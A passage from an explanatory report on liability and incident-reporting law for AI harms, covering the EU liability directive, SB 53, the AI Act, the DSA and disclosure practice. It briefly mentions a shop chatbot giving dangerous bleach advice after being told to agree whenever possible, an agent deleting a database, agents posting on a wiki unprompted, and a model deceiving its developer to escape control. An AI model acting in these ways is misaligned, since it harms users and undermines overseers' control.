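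Once a claimant has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. A company that deleted its logs or never recorded its prompt versions could find that presumption hard to rebut.

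The directive may not cover every dangerous answer, because it treats software as a product but not information. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the EU's highest court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is like the newspaper's advice. The injured person could reply that the software itself is defective because it keeps producing dangerous answers. The second argument seems stronger, since the product itself generates the advice, but courts have not yet decided the question.

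The directive does not cover some losses. Moffatt lost only money, so he would have had no claim under it, and neither would a company whose agent deleted a business database. Lost wages that follow from an injury can count, which helps the shop's customer. Products placed on the market before the start date stay under the old rules, but a substantial update can count as placing a new product on the market. Most versions of chatbots that change every few months could therefore come under the new rules quite soon.

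### Reporting duties and deadlines

Compensation comes after someone has been hurt and made a claim. Reporting laws are supposed to make companies tell the authorities sooner, but each law covers only certain companies and events.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most computationally demanding models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
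| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Regular assessments of wider risks | Yearly, with no deadline for a single bad answer |

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), it covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It therefore applies to a few leading developers, not to ordinary deployers. The covered developers report to the California Office of Emergency Services, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

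The law defines "critical safety incident" so narrowly that a chatbot giving one person fatal advice would not normally qualify. The term covers loss of control over a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights, if this leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises the risk of one. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

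The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing yearly summaries by 1 January 2027. The summaries will be anonymous, so they may show that a type of incident is becoming more common but not which company's product is responsible.

The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) covers a wider range of harm. Serious incidents include one death, serious harm to one person's health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The time limit for reporting starts when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, but the provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely link to its system. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

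The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A team that edits a live prompt to see what happens could break this rule. It can avoid doing so by saving the faulty version and running its ablations on a copy.

These deadlines have little practical effect yet. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form in *AI Act* (2025) and said that the rules would apply from August 2026. A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such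 as medical devices. Whether or not the amendment formally moved Article 73 itself, the article applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the main rules for those systems do not apply until those dates.

Article 55 of the AI Act already separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. It could cover a death linked to a chatbot in Europe even if the chatbot is not a high-risk system. But the developer would have to recognise that its model may have led to the death, and it might learn of the case only when the family complains or sues.

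The Digital Services Act differs in requiring the largest services to look for patterns of harm. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to comply with the additional duties. Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* puts the deadline at the end of November, but that is only three months after the designation.

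OpenAI will have to assess risks including illegal content, harm to minors and damage to users' physical and mental well-being, and then take reasonable measures against them. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the company must also set up an independent compliance team, pay for a yearly outside audit and give regulators data on request. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

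It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the duties will apply to its search function. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. If OpenAI assessed only answers that use search, it could leave out long private conversations about suicide, where the risk to well-being may be greatest. Users can't easily tell the two functions apart, so the Commission has good reason to ask for an assessment of the whole product.

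### Two failures that fall through the gaps

The shop's bleach advice triggers none of these duties. The shop has never trained a model, so SB 53 does not apply to it, and the incident would not count as critical even for the model's developer. A chatbot that answers questions about homeware is not a high-risk system under the AI Act. The shop is far too small for the extra duties in the Digital Services Act. If one of the customers had suffered serious lung damage in the EU and the shop had told the developer, the developer might have had to report it under Article 55 of the AI Act.

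The alleged advice on epilepsy medicine is much more serious. SB 53 covers developers like OpenAI, but a single death after bad advice involves neither a catastrophe nor, on any ordinary reading, a loss of control over the model. Article 73 would probably not apply even after 2027, because a medical question alone doesn't make a general chatbot a high-risk system. Under the Digital Services Act, OpenAI may have to consider dangerous health answers in its yearly assessment, but it doesn't have to report this one. As with the bleach, Article 55 might require a report if such a death occurred in the EU.

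There are reasons for these gaps. An authority that received a report of every bad answer would have no time to read them, and small companies would spend money on forms instead of testing. But deaths and hospital stays that a company has good reason to connect to its product are rare enough to report individually. Lawmakers could extend SB 53 to these cases without including every rude or inaccurate answer. Until they do, companies can set the same threshold for themselves.

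### What to tell users and the public

People who received dangerous advice need to know what was wrong with it and what to do now. They need this before the company has found the cause, so the first warning should be short. A later message can explain the decision behind the failure, what has changed and how to claim compensation. The shop promised the customer who sent report 4127 an answer by 17 March, and it could write:

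> We promised to tell you what we found about report 4127. Between 11 February and 3 March, our chatbot told 57 customers that they could put limescale remover on bleach. This is never safe, because it releases chlorine gas. We had told the chatbot to say yes whenever it could, and we did not test that change for safety. We have rewritten its instructions and added a filter that checks its replies. Our latest tests went well, but we will keep checking for ten weeks before we call the problem fixed. If the advice made you ill or cost you money, you can reply to this message, and the shop's director will answer within a week.

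The shop does not mention its supplier, because their dispute doesn't help the customer. It also doesn't apologise on behalf of the chatbot, as if the software had made the decision. An insurer might object to such a frank account, so the shop should check its policy before sending it. The safety warning couldn't wait for that check, so the shop has already sent it separately.

Eight of the 57 customers left no address, so the shop can reach them only by putting a notice on its website and beside the chatbot. The best argument for telling the public about larger failures is that companies seldom have a complete list of the people affected, and some of those people may not realise that a chatbot's advice caused their problem. A public notice also lets other companies test their products for the same flaw and gives outsiders an account they can check.

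There are serious arguments against publishing everything. Details of a flaw can help attackers before it is fixed, and an account of one person's crisis can identify them even without a name. Early explanations are often wrong. Frequent notices about minor faults could lead users to ignore important ones.

Companies worry most about lawsuits, and they have some reason to. In their October suits, the eight states raised concerns about "rogue" agents and cited OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The states would have had less to quote from a company that had published nothing. Many American courts bar claimants from using a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, but that rule generally protects written admissions less.

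Staying silent about a failure also carries legal risks. Outsiders may find the incident, as they did with the posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, and the company then has to explain both the failure and the decision to hide it. The states' main complaint is about claims of safety, and a company that discloses its failures is less open to that charge. Lawmakers could make disclosure less risky by limiting how claimants may use a report that a company volunteers soon after an incident, while leaving the underlying records available to courts.

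A sensible compromise is to release different information at different times. The company should warn people in danger at once and, within days, confirm publicly that the failure happened and which product it affected. It can withhold a working attack until the repair is ready and competitors have had time to test their own systems against the attack. It should keep personal details private unless the person or their family agrees to share them. It can publish a full review once staff know the cause.

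Reporting a user to the police requires more care because the company's own product may have helped shape the conversation. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. The man had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer says OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

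If the lawyer is right, investigators could not tell whether ChatGPT had discouraged, ignored or encouraged the plan. Its replies might strengthen or weaken the case against the man, and they might also reveal a fault in ChatGPT. OpenAI should send the whole relevant exchange whenever it refers someone. Families need information too. Constantin reports that since July 2026, parents have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's linked account over violence. The company is also working on alerts for temporary pauses.

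### OpenAI's planned safety report

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027 that will cover violence prevention, other safety issues and how well the company's safeguards work. The table compares the contents Rijo lists with the details readers would need to judge them.

| What OpenAI has promised | What readers would need |
|---|---|
| How it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to harm | How many dangerous conversations the systems miss, and how many harmless ones they flag |
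| Anonymised examples of violence-related harm | How staff chose the examples, and whether they include failures |
| New safeguards and policy changes | The date of each change and the failure rate before and after it |
| "Relevant data" to support its findings | The same measures in every edition, with totals as well as percentages |

OpenAI says it will share "meaningful findings", leaving the company to decide which findings qualify. To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer. Two cases out of more than 200 cannot show how often a referral prevents harm or how often it leads police to someone who posed no danger.

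The planned report also seems to focus on what users do. That suits threats of violence, where the user may be the source of the danger, but is much less suited to bad medical advice. OpenAI could add a section on harm from ChatGPT's answers, listing each confirmed type of failure, how many people it reached and whether the fix kept working. The section could start with dangerous advice about medicines, which no law discussed here would reliably make public.
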